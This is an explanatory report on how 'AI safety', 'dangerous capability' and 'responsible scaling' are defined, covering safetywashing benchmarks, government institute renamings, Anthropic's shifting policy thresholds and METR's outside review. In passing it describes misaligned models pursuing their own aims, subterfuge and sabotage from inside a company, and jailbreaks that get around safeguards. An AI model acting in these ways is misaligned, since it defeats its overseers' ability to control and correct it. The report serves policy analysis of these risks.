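One of the 60 projects shows how hard it would be to tell whether applicants are relabelling their work as safety research. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing an optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters during training. Current optimisers produce strong models, but it is hard to predict which of many possible solutions they will settle on. The new one follows a known probability distribution, which might let developers steer training towards better-behaved models.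 The project will also test whether a related change to the model's design makes training faster and improves performance. A sceptic could call this capabilities research with a safety application attached, while a supporter could say that unpredictable training is itself a safety problem. The institute had openly asked people to look for such connections. To show that applicants relabel their work, someone would have to compare successful proposals with the same researchers' earlier papers and check whether the research had changed or only its description.

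The evidence about companies is somewhat better. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. About 39% concerned better use of human feedback, which also makes chatbots more useful to customers. They found no papers on risks from interactions between AI systems, and none on controlling models that might be working against their developers. This roughly fits a preference for safety research that also improves products, although interpretability, which has a less obvious commercial use, came second at 24%. Companies may also keep some safety research unpublished. Delaney and colleagues concede that there is "no clear boundary" between safety and capabilities research. They wanted to help other funders find neglected work, and both Open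 Philanthropy and the British institute asked for research on control the following year.

### A test for "safetywashing"

Ren and colleagues, many of them at the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, wanted to settle such boundary disputes by measurement. They use "safetywashing" to mean presenting work as safety research when it improves safety no more than it improves a model's other qualities. For example, a company might train a larger model and advertise its higher score on a "safety" benchmark, a standard test of some desirable property.

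To check for this, they collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks of general ability, in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, and put all the benchmarks on the same scale. They then used principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, to find the weighted combination of benchmarks on which the models differed most. If B is the table of scores, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and PC₁ is the list of weights, then

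capability score of model i = (B · PC₁)ᵢ

This number accounted for about 71% of the variation in the models' results. The last step was to rank the models by capability score and by each safety benchmark, scored so that higher always meant safer, and to calculate the Spearman correlation between the capability ranking and each safety ranking. The correlation is 100% if the rankings are identical and −100% if one is the reverse of the other.

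For comparison, scores on the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams, have a correlation of 81.5%. The ability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. A safety benchmark whose correlation with ability is in that range may therefore be mostly another test of ability. Ren and colleagues treated correlations below 40% as low.

| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with ability |
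|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Correct answers about long texts (used in research on overseeing stronger models) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Conversation that people would prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups alike in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting prompts meant to defeat safeguards | −31.4% |
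| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Around half of the benchmarks tested were closely tied to model ability. The "alignment" benchmarks measured how much people liked a model's answers, which is close to the product sense of the word. People tend to like answers from more capable models.

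Sometimes the result depended on which formula was used. A model is well calibrated if about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while the root-mean-square calibration error had only 20.1%. They differ because the Brier score adds a calibration error to a second term, p(1 − p), where p is the chance that the model is right. Suppose one model gives every answer with 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time, and another does the same at 90%. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their Brier scores are 0.24 and 0.09, and lower is better. A developer could report a lower Brier score as better calibration when the model had only become more accurate.

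Ren and colleagues also give a real example of a misused benchmark. BBQ, a test of social bias, has an ambiguous part, which checks whether a model falls back on stereotypes, and an unambiguous part, included for comparison, which mainly checks reading comprehension. Google DeepMind reported results on the unambiguous part as a safety measure, even though scores on that part had a 76.8% correlation with ability. This is stronger evidence of mislabelling than any they give about grants, though it could have been a mistake.

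A low correlation with ability doesn't show that a benchmark is good, since one that produced random numbers would also pass the test. A strongly negative correlation is ambiguous too. The weapons benchmark is correlated with ability about as strongly as QuALITY is, but negatively. Ren and colleagues consider it safe from safetywashing because a company cannot improve its score just by building a more capable model. Their test therefore measures how easily a company could mislead people with a benchmark, not whether the benchmark measures something separate from ability. Their results come from models available in 2024, and they recommend repeating the check as training methods change. They left out interpretability and other areas without established benchmarks, so a funder cannot use the test to check whether much of its own portfolio is really about safety.

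They also proposed defining AI safety as a set of research goals that can be measured separately from general improvements in capability. This would make budgets easier to defend, but it fits badly with ordinary usage. If stronger models invent fewer court cases, lawyers are safer from that mistake, whether or not safety research caused the improvement. The definition works better as advice to spend money on problems that larger models won't solve anyway, which is how the forum post *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* presents the paper's findings.

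### An older meaning of "safety"

Engineers had a definition of safety long before chatbots existed. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) quotes a standard that defines it as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". Somebody first has to decide how much risk people will accept from a particular system in a particular setting, as regulators did for nuclear power. Engineers then have to show that the system stays below that level. For a protective device such as an emergency shut-off, the strictest of four common grades allows at most one failure in every 10,000 times the device is needed.

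Khlaaf and Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, accuse AI developers of "safety revisionism", which means using safety engineers' terms while dropping the requirements attached to them. A safety case, for example, is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The acceptable level of risk has to be set before the case is made, and they object that Google DeepMind's safety framework uses a safety case to help set it. "Red-teaming" in cybersecurity means staging a realistic attack to see whether an organisation notices and responds, but in AI it usually means trying to get a model to produce something harmful.

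By their reasoning, even a benchmark that passed Ren and colleagues' test would show little about safety, because no general score can establish that a system is safe for a specific use. Aviation regulators, for example, approve a specific aircraft design against specific requirements and have no test for vehicles in general. The borrowed vocabulary poses the most risk to officials who approve a military system because the term "safety case" sounds familiar.

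The complaint counts against the immaturity explanation, because a demanding meaning of "safety" was already available to developers. But that meaning is difficult to apply to a general-purpose model. The same model may write poems, manage a database and answer questions about viruses, and nobody has agreed how much risk is tolerable in each case. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that the public should decide this through democratic institutions, and that developers have decided it themselves instead. They show that the new meanings suit companies, but not that companies adopted them for that reason, and they allow that the weakening of standards may be inadvertent. They also treat worries about a model's own aims as speculative, a position that was easier to maintain before Anthropic's 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview.

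### Too broad or too narrow

Yudkowsky complains that people have stretched the term "AI safety". He told Albergotti (2024), in *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'*, that preventing AI from killing everyone and getting banks to make fair loans with it are different problems and need different names. He suspected that bias researchers, many of whom scorned the idea of extinction, were broadening the term to end work on extinction risk. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, suggested, more mildly, that people who mean deepfakes should use that word.

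Alondra Nelson, who led the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, gives a different history. She says academics and company trust-and-safety teams had always used "safety" broadly, and the British government narrowed it in 2023 to technical problems with future advanced systems. Deepak P. (2024), in *AI Safety*, thinks the narrow meaning suits powerful institutions. If a hiring system rejects someone for reasons connected with race and gives no explanation, the applicant may never be able to prove it. If safety covered only visible failures, the system's makers could still call it safe. He takes technology bosses' enthusiasm for "AI safety" as a sign that it does not threaten them.

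Each side accuses the other of taking the word "safety", which fits the disagreement explanation well. Money and authority give them a reason to fight over it. In 2024 the US AI Safety Institute's mandate ranged from nuclear weapons to privacy and workforce skills, so whoever defined safety had a say in what a federal agency worked on. One person at a meeting of White House advisers told Albergotti about a worry that conservatives would come to see AI safety as "woke AI".

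### The renamed institutes

The British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and said that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. If Nelson is right, the institute had never paid much attention to either, so the new name mostly made an existing exclusion explicit. The institute still uses the word "safety" in its Alignment Project, which began five months after the change and seeks to reduce "safety and security risks" from misaligned systems. For its smaller Challenge Fund, the institute asked for research that "aligns with AISI's remit", which leaves the definition to the institute.

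The American change went further. In June 2025 the Commerce Department turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. CDO Magazine's *AI Safety Institute Renamed as Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) reports the department's complaint that "censorship and regulations" had been justified in the language of national security. The centre stayed inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and NIST (2025) described it as industry's "primary point of contact" in government for testing. ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* lists its new tasks, which cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, already concerns of the old institute, as well as assessing foreign AI systems and the state of international competition. Privacy and workforce skills seem to have been dropped. In *Commerce Transforms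 Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, Chris MacKenzie of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation still welcomed the survival of the institute's "core mission" under a new name.

The next change was almost entirely to the name. In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", and the centre became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The remit in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* opens with nearly the same sentence as in 2025, with "commercial AI systems" changed to "commercial SI systems". The centre's work also continued. NIST lists draft guidance on measuring how much "SI" helps people do dangerous things, next to a notice about a Chinese company's new "AI model".

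The order gave "superintelligence", already a vague word, a second meaning that covers any commercial chatbot. Officials have taken the order seriously. *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?* (Hendrix, 2026) describes the homeland security secretary correcting a reporter who said "AI" during a nationwide halt to air traffic. But *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that some agencies still use the old term and that the meaning of the new one remains unclear. Agencies could adopt the word the president demanded without defining it.

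## "Dangerous capability": thresholds that are written down but hard to apply

Frontier developers define "dangerous capability", at least on paper, through the capability thresholds in their safety frameworks. These definitions are much narrower than anyone's definition of "alignment" or "safety", but they are hard to apply when a company has to decide whether a finished model meets them.

### How a threshold works

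A company begins with a threat model, an account of how its AI could contribute to a disaster. For example, a biology graduate who wants to make a weapon would normally fail at one of several difficult steps, but a chatbot could help with them. The company decides how much help would be too much, and that level is the capability threshold. It then chooses proxy tests to estimate whether a model has crossed the threshold, and decides in advance which safeguards such a model needs, such as filters on users' requests and protection against theft.

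*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) describes the ideal framework as a set of if-then rules. If a measurable sign of risk reaches a certain level, a measure of how well the safeguards work must reach a matching level. A company that cannot meet the safeguard level should pause. The company should derive both levels from its risk tolerance, the most risk it will accept, stated as a probability and a severity of harm. Both levels should also include a safety margin, because models can gain abilities unexpectedly.

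Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in force until February 2026, let the company release a model that either was "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds or had crossed one with the required safeguards already in place.

To use the first ground, a company needs evidence that its model lacks a dangerous ability. It gets much of this evidence from rule-out tests. A model that fails such a test probably lacks the ability, but it may also lack the ability if it passes. Once models routinely pass, the test is "saturated" and the company needs other evidence.

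### Words without tests

The July 2026 edition of the policy, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), contains four thresholds.

| Threshold | Key wording | Words with no test attached |
|---|---|---|
| Known types of chemical or biological weapon | Models that can "significantly help" people with basic technical training | "Significantly"; "serious potential" for catastrophe |
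| New types of chemical or biological weapon | Models that can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" required | "Functionally substitute" |
| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Models that people rely on heavily, with "extensive access to sensitive assets" and "moderate capacity" for acting alone and for subterfuge | "Extensive"; "moderate" |
| Automated research | Models that can "fully automate, or otherwise dramatically accelerate" the work of large research teams | "Dramatically", which has a numerical definition but no agreed way to measure it |

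Anthropic admits in the same document that it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will settle whether a model has crossed a threshold. In footnotes to the second threshold, it explains that the scarce experts might number in the hundreds, that the team using the model might have millions of dollars, and that the harm would be at least comparable to COVID-19. These details clarify who and what the threshold covers, but they don't give an evaluator a way to find out whether a model can stand in for one of those experts.

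Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, called for a sixfold "scaling buffer" between the models it tested and the next threshold. According to the change log in Anthropic (2026), the company later found that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the buffer. Its techniques could not predict a buffer with confidence, so it had relied on rough estimates. In 2024 it replaced the number with a more general requirement. This looks like immaturity, since the company had written down a precise rule before anyone knew how to follow it.

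That explanation fits hacking less well. Anthropic has no formal threshold for hacking, although an evaluator can safely let a model attack a practice network. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had exhausted the company's hacking tests, solving nearly all the challenges in one of them. Anthropic said that hacking ability needs ongoing assessment. A threshold is hard to set because finding flaws in software helps defenders as well as attackers, and a test of skill does not show which side gains more. But the same is true of much of biology, and Anthropic has two thresholds for that.

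### Could Claude Opus 4.6 replace a junior researcher?

Anthropic's decision about Opus 4.6 shows what happens when tests can no longer settle whether a model has crossed a threshold. The policy then in force had a threshold for models that could "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher" at the company. Such a model might speed up AI development so much that nobody could assess the risks in time, or it might pursue its own aims from inside the company. For a model over the threshold, the policy required strong security, which Anthropic already had, and a written case explaining the risks from misaligned goals and how the company had reduced them.

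Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 reports the results of several automated tests. In one, the model had to make low-level computer code run faster. Anthropic estimated that a human expert would need about 40 hours to achieve a 300-fold speedup. Opus 4.6 achieved a 190-fold speedup with the company's standard scaffold (the software that lets a model use tools and work through a long task) and a 427-fold speedup with an experimental one. It also made a small language model train 34 times faster, where a fourfold speedup would have matched the expert's solution. On a separate set of research tasks it scored 0.61, and only a score below 0.6 would have ruled out its having reached the threshold.

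The model failed about a third of the harder checks on a compiler it wrote for an unfamiliar programming language. It also fell just short on a set of difficult software repairs, solving an average of 21.2 out of 45 when the pass mark was 22.5. Anthropic meant the repairs to test for a lower level of ability than the tasks the model had passed, which suggests that the tests did not measure a single scale of difficulty.

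Anthropic concluded that most of these tests were saturated and planned to stop using them. It did not treat the passes as proof that the model had crossed the threshold, consistent with how it had described the tests. Anthropic then based its decision mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff.

Anthropic asked respondents whether three months of improvements to the surrounding software could turn Opus 4.6 into a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do the job. The company had set no pass mark in advance, though it expected a model that crossed the threshold to get "many affirmative responses".

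Staff then contacted the five who had not answered "unlikely". Some had given answers that were hard to reconcile, such as doubting that the model could handle a week-long task even with human help. Anthropic reported that all five had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection, and it gave the final result as none out of 16.

There were other reasons to doubt that the model could do the job. Staff complained that it lacked "taste", struggled to revise its plans and lost track of large bodies of code. A separate review of internal use found that it had failed many tasks a new researcher would have found straightforward. But when Anthropic asked staff how much the model increased their productivity, the answers ranged from 30% to 700%. Some of that spread must come from differences between jobs, and some probably comes from guessing.

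Anthropic openly called its decision that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold "more tenuous than for any previous model", placed itself in a "gray zone", and expected models in the near future to cross. It also disclosed that its engineers, short of time, had used Opus 4.6 to repair the software that was testing the model. A company has reasons to avoid announcing that it has crossed a threshold, but in this instance Anthropic did not use the doubt to avoid the extra work. It wrote the case about misaligned goals as if the model had crossed.

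### An outside review

The survey was also the main evidence in a risk report Anthropic published the same month, which put the risk of catastrophe from automated research at "very low". In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with the conclusion but finds the evidence for it inadequate.

METR's most serious objection to the survey is that its lowest answer, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", is too broad. If all 16 people had believed there was a 40% chance that the model could soon replace a junior researcher, they would all have chosen that answer. Anthropic could then have reported that nobody thought the model met the threshold, even though they all saw a large risk that it did. METR suggested adding an option such as "<1%", or letting people write in any percentage.

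The wording could also have influenced the answers. Staff were told in the survey's introduction that it was one of the main inputs on "ruling out or in" the next safety level, and the crucial question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied a higher risk, and such an answer may be harder to defend in conversation than on a form. METR saw summaries of those conversations and had no reason to think that anyone had applied strong pressure. Based on its own experiments on programmers' productivity, METR also doubted that people can accurately judge AI's effect on their work.

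One of the five never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. METR (2026) objected in its original review that Anthropic had counted this as a negative response. It would have been more accurate to say that 15 people put the chance below 50% and one did not answer directly. METR expected Anthropic to correct this and dropped the objection from an updated version of the review.

METR also questioned whether the threshold was in the right place. If AI carried out every experiment while people only chose the direction of the research, the work would not be fully automated, but progress could still speed up enormously. METR thought Anthropic had not properly justified its assumption that AI research would be automated before other dangerous kinds of research, though it considered the assumption probably correct.

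METR agreed with the conclusion largely because of outside evidence. It had tested Opus 4.6 itself, and months of public use had produced no credible report of the model automating a whole field. Anthropic did not have most of this evidence when it released the model. The review was also not fully independent, because Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, though Anthropic made no redactions and METR hopes to end the veto arrangement.

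The immaturity explanation accounts for only part of this episode. Nobody has a reliable short test for whether a model could do a researcher's whole job. Anthropic could in principle give a model the job for three months and see. That would be legal and safe, unlike a test of weapon-making, but perhaps too slow for a company that releases a new model every few months. But adding the missing answer option would have been easy and required no new science. Haste explains the omission at least as well as any wish for a convenient answer, though competition is one reason the company was in a hurry.

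### A threshold rewritten three times

Anthropic had two research thresholds when it released Opus 4.6. The lower one concerned the entry-level researcher, and the upper one concerned a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress. The company rewrote its policy later that month and has since revised the wording twice.

| Version | What it takes to cross the threshold |
|---|---|
| 2.2, until February 2026 | Lower: automating an entry-level researcher's work. Upper: fitting two years of average 2018–2024 growth in effective training compute (computing power adjusted for better methods) into one |
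| 3.0, February 2026 | Fitting two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Replacing Anthropic's entire research and engineering staff at a competitive cost, or doubling the rate of progress expected without AI's help |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Replacing the entire staff, or doubling both the rate expected without AI's help and the fastest sustained rate seen before AI contributed much |

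Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) removed the lower threshold within weeks of the company's prediction that a model would soon cross it. By the tests set out earlier, this is what one would expect if incentives shaped the wording. But it also added a threshold for AI systems with opportunities for high-stakes sabotage, which covers much the same worry about misaligned goals. This threshold applies once sabotage is "plausible", which could happen long before a model can do a researcher's whole job. The new version was looser in other ways, and it dropped an earlier commitment, described in GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, to pause if the company could not put adequate safeguards in place in time.

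The April change addressed an ambiguity that readers had pointed out. Doubling "progress" could mean doubling the improvement in AI systems or doubling the productivity of researchers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) uses the first meaning, which is harder to achieve because researchers who get twice as much done do not necessarily improve AI systems twice as much.

It also gave an example in which developers normally triple their computing power and make their methods three times as efficient each year, for a combined ninefold gain (3 × 3). Two normal years would give an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), so doubling the rate of progress means achieving that gain in one year.

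The July revision matters if progress would otherwise have slowed. For example, as the easy gains run out, the yearly gain without AI's help might fall from ninefold to threefold. If AI tools bring it back up to ninefold, progress is twice as fast as it would have been without them, because two years at the slower rate would also give 3 × 3 = 9. The model has then arguably crossed the threshold under the April wording, but it has not under the July wording, because the yearly gain is no larger than before.

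Anthropic's reason was that progress in such a case might continue at a steady pace. It wanted the threshold to mark the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI at an increasing rate, and it conceded that this "has proven difficult to operationalize". That purpose is sensible, but under the new wording AI could be responsible for most of the company's progress without crossing the threshold.

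The July change does not seem to have affected a decision so far. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that in August, Anthropic said AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. The company would probably have reached the same conclusion under the April wording.

The definition has become more detailed, but the evidence has become harder for outsiders to check. In April Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold, but "with less confidence than for any prior model". Its main reason was that staff used the model every day and it did not seem close to replacing them, which the company acknowledged was hard to demonstrate to anyone else. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on ai.rud.is, notes that the company still rated the risk from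 automated research as low in August, but with less conviction and with its best tests saturated. Anthropic again judged the risk low for the later Claude Fable 5.1 and described the model as "well below" its human researchers, and METR's testing led to the same conclusion.

METR also draws reassurance from months of public use, which unreleased models haven't had. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that by August Anthropic had an unreleased model more capable than Claude Mythos 5. Outsiders have to rely on what the company shows them about such a model.

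### Biology, where better tests have not settled the question

The immaturity explanation is strongest for biological weapons. Anthropic cannot run the direct test, so it has tried indirect ones, some of them expensive, and still has trouble interpreting the results.

Written questions are the cheapest way to test for dangerous capabilities. Opus 4.6 scored 48% on a difficult virology test on which experts averaged 22%. It scored 60% on a set of questions about unusual biological engineering, while biologists with PhDs had scored 14% on a sample of them. But Anthropic did not know what score on the second test would indicate danger. It also worried about a "frog-boiling effect", in which each model is only slightly better than the last and nobody notices when the models pass an important point.

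Trials with people are closer to the real threat. In one, experts with PhDs used a model to help them write a full laboratory protocol for recreating a difficult virus. Graders counted how many of 18 possible critical failures each protocol contained.

| Model | Time allowed | Average score | Critical failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 days | 0.50 | 8.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 days | 0.61 | 5.6 |
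| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 days | 0.52 | 6.6 |

Opus 4.6 appeared less helpful than its predecessor in the trials. But people with more time also made fewer mistakes, so time limits may have affected the results as much as the models did. Anthropic acknowledged that the differing conditions could explain some of the gap.

Anthropic also lowered the average number of critical failures below which a result counts as an important signal, from 4.5 in earlier rounds to 1.8 for Opus 4.6. A model therefore has to help considerably more to trigger the warning. Opus 4.5 had come within about one failure of the old threshold, which makes the timing look convenient. Anthropic said it had consulted experts and that the new threshold better reflected the obstacles people meet when they take a protocol into a laboratory. It gave no date for the change, so an outsider cannot tell whether it came before or after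 the results. Opus 4.6 did not cross either threshold, so the decision would have been the same under the old one.

Even a perfect trial of this kind would not show whether people could carry out the protocols they wrote. Experts disagree about how much hands-on skill matters. Anthropic also admits that it has a limited understanding of who might attempt such an attack and what they can already do, partly because governments restrict the relevant information. In the post announcing version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic (2026) called this a "zone of ambiguity", in which even a laboratory trial had left the answer unclear.

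Better wording would not have solved this problem for Anthropic, but the company did not simply take advantage of it. In 2025 it gave Claude Opus 4 stronger protections against weapons misuse without having established that the model needed them. In May 2026 it rewrote the threshold for new types of weapon, making it broader in one respect and narrower in another. The old wording covered only disasters "far beyond" COVID-19, while the new one includes disasters on the same scale, a change that a company seeking only more freedom would have had no reason to make. But to meet the threshold, a model must now be able to replace a rare expert, where previously it only had to help a team significantly.

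### What twelve frameworks have in common

Anthropic publishes more about its thresholds than most companies do, so its difficulties are easier to see. Stelling and colleagues, of the risk-management organisation SaferAI, compared the frameworks of 12 developers, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, by scoring them on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave a quotation and a reason for each of the 780 scores.

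The median score was 18%. Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company adopting the group's best practice on every criterion would score 54%, though this varied a good deal by subject.

| Subject | Best practices combined | Median company |
|---|---|---|
| Governance (who decides and who checks) | 75% | 20% |
| Treating risks | 54% | 21% |
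| Identifying risks | 47% | 16% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 39% | 17% |

The scoring recorded whether a framework included a commitment without judging how good it was, and a company may do more or less in practice than its framework promises. Another team might have scored some passages differently. Low scores were also likely because the standard comes from industries that have had decades to learn from accidents.

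The differences between subjects are more informative than the overall scores. Setting thresholds is part of risk analysis, where even the industry's best practices combined score only 39%. A plausible reason is that nobody yet knows how to do it well. Companies could improve their governance without any new science, by copying arrangements that banks and airlines already use. Yet the median score for having an executive in charge of risk was zero, and seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit.

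Risk tolerance lies somewhere in between. Every company scored below 25% on defining one, and many relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable conditions. Nobody can yet calculate the chance that a particular model will cause a catastrophe, which makes a numerical limit hard to use. But a company can decide how much risk is acceptable before it knows how to measure that risk. It may prefer not to, because publishing the number of deaths it was prepared to risk would attract a lot of attention.

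Much of the remaining looseness is in what companies say they will do. Most frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for drastic steps like pausing development. Stelling and colleagues allow that this may be a practical response to technical uncertainty. Companies also have a legal reason for caution, because California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, and a company that promises only to consider a pause is much less likely to break its promise.

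## "Responsible scaling": a company commitment from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 was the first safety framework of its kind, and GovAI counts 11 other companies that have since adopted something similar. The policy committed Anthropic to stop scaling up its models or delay releasing them whenever its safety measures fell behind. Anthropic withdrew that commitment in February 2026. The policy is a good place to check whether wording loosens as a threshold approaches, because the company keeps dated versions and a change log, and several of the people involved have argued about the changes in public.

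### A firm promise with a gap in it

The first version sorted safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Models with more dangerous abilities needed a higher level.

Much of the policy was precise. Anthropic described a catastrophe as, for example, thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, caused directly by an AI model and impossible without it. The company would run its full set of tests every three months. It specified that testers should use 1% of computing power to draw out a model's abilities, and it set the sixfold buffer that it later found it could not measure. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, Anthropic called its commitment to pause "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy and stressed that it was acting unilaterally.

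Anthropic described only ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail. In 2026 it explained that it had "intentionally" left ASL-4 and higher levels largely undefined, because it was hard to specify safeguards for models several generations away. This was sensible by Kaplow's reasoning, but it meant that Anthropic had promised to pause until it met a standard it had not yet written.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite, recalls in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that people at Anthropic generally expected the higher levels to require protecting a model's weights, its parameters, from hackers working for a government. The research organisation RAND has described the strictest form of such protection as "currently not possible". So although the policy defined the higher levels vaguely, meeting them with little effort would have disappointed nearly everyone who had read it.

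### Looser requirements under the same headline

When Anthropic rewrote the policy in October 2024, it still called the document, at the top, "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable, but it made the requirements more flexible. According to the change log in Anthropic's current version, the company replaced tests chosen in advance with a general argument that a model was far enough from the thresholds. It doubled the maximum time between full assessments to six months, because the old schedule had left staff too little time to improve the tests. It also changed a threshold for models that could copy themselves and survive without human help into a "checkpoint", which would lead to more testing but no longer automatically trigger stricter safeguards.

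Anthropic also made parts of the policy stricter. It added a threshold for automated AI research and created an internal process for challenging its own assessments. Because some changes were looser and others stricter, the company seems to have been learning as it revised the policy.

Anthropic made two changes in 2025, closer to its first use of ASL-3 safeguards that May. It had originally promised to define the tests for each level by the time it developed models at the level below. In March it dropped this promise, arguing that dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat levels, and promised instead to reconsider the whole list whenever it upgraded its safeguards. In May it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, which no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that weapons misuse was more likely to come from people tricking a public model than from an employee stealing one,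 and that few employees could manage the theft.

Anthropic dropped its commitment to define the level after ASL-3 two months before it first needed ASL-3, and it made ASL-3 easier to meet just as it came into force. Its reasons for both changes are respectable, but the changes are what the incentive explanation predicts. However, Anthropic also applied ASL-3 before it was sure that its model needed it, which a company looking only for a way out of its commitments would not have done.

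Over the same period, the escape clause widened to cover ordinary competition with a careless rival. In the first version, as GovAI recounts, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". Its example was a "clearly bad actor" scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, where AI would help to stop it. From 2024, the company could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall danger, including the danger from its own models, and press the US government to act.

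### What version 3.0 removed, kept and added

Anthropic never used the clause. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy instead.

| Part of the policy | Before | From version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Pause if the necessary safeguards are not ready | Delay only if Anthropic is clearly ahead, or if all its competitors have strong safeguards |
| ASL-3 safeguards | In force | Still in force |
| Protection against theft by governments | Expected at higher levels | A recommendation to the whole industry |
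| Case that AI research risks are acceptable | Due once a model could replace an entry-level researcher | A recommendation, at a higher threshold |
| Plans for better safeguards | Broad standards for later levels | A public "Roadmap" of specific but non-binding goals |
| Public account of risk | Reports on particular models | A Risk Report every three to six months, covering some unreleased models too |

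The company kept most of its oversight measures, including an officer responsible for the policy, an anonymous channel for staff to report violations, and a yearly outside check that it had followed its own procedures. It dropped nuclear and radiological weapons from the list of dangers without giving a reason. The policy also no longer gave figures for deaths and damage. Anthropic now described catastrophic risk as "the most severe potential harms", such as threats to human existence, and said it was using the term in its plain meaning.

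The new policy changed when Anthropic would pause. Under the old policy, Anthropic began with demanding safeguards and could relax them if competitors had weaker ones. Now it begins with the safeguards it already has and adds demanding ones only in certain conditions. It will delay development if it has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon build a model over the automated-research threshold, or "strong evidence" that every competitor at that level can make a good argument for safety. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether either condition applies. In April 2026 it added that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases.

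Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite. Its thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected, so it could not use them to persuade others that the danger was real. Governments had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. And no company could meet the highest requirements by itself. Anthropic could have kept the old structure by defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 in a way that made compliance easy, but it thought this would go against the policy's purpose.

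Later revisions were smaller. Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps to oversee the company, the power to request outside reviews. In July 2026 the company changed its promise about who would see complete Risk Reports from all staff with ordinary clearance to at least 200 employees. It also promised to tell the public whenever it removed something from the published version. As of early December 2026, Anthropic still lists the July version, 3.4, as current.

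### Karnofsky's case for promising less

Karnofsky helped METR develop the idea of responsible scaling policies in 2023, before joining Anthropic full-time in January 2025. He wanted such policies to push companies to build safeguards quickly, to test practices that might later become law, and to build agreement about the risks. He says getting companies to pause voluntarily was never a core aim, partly because he did not think a responsible developer would help by slowing down alone.

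His main argument is that the value of a rigid commitment depends on how well its author predicted the future. A commitment based on a correct prediction makes it harder to do the wrong thing later. But if the prediction was wrong, people spend their time satisfying a rule that no longer reduces much risk, and the rule can turn colleagues against safety work in general.

Karnofsky's examples come from ASL-3. He counts the work on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards, as a partial success. Besides good research, blocking weapons-related requests required engineers to build filters into the company's products, other staff to deal with customers who were blocked by mistake, and someone to decide who deserved an exemption. Most of these people had other priorities, and he doubts they would have cooperated so well without a published goal that the leadership supported.

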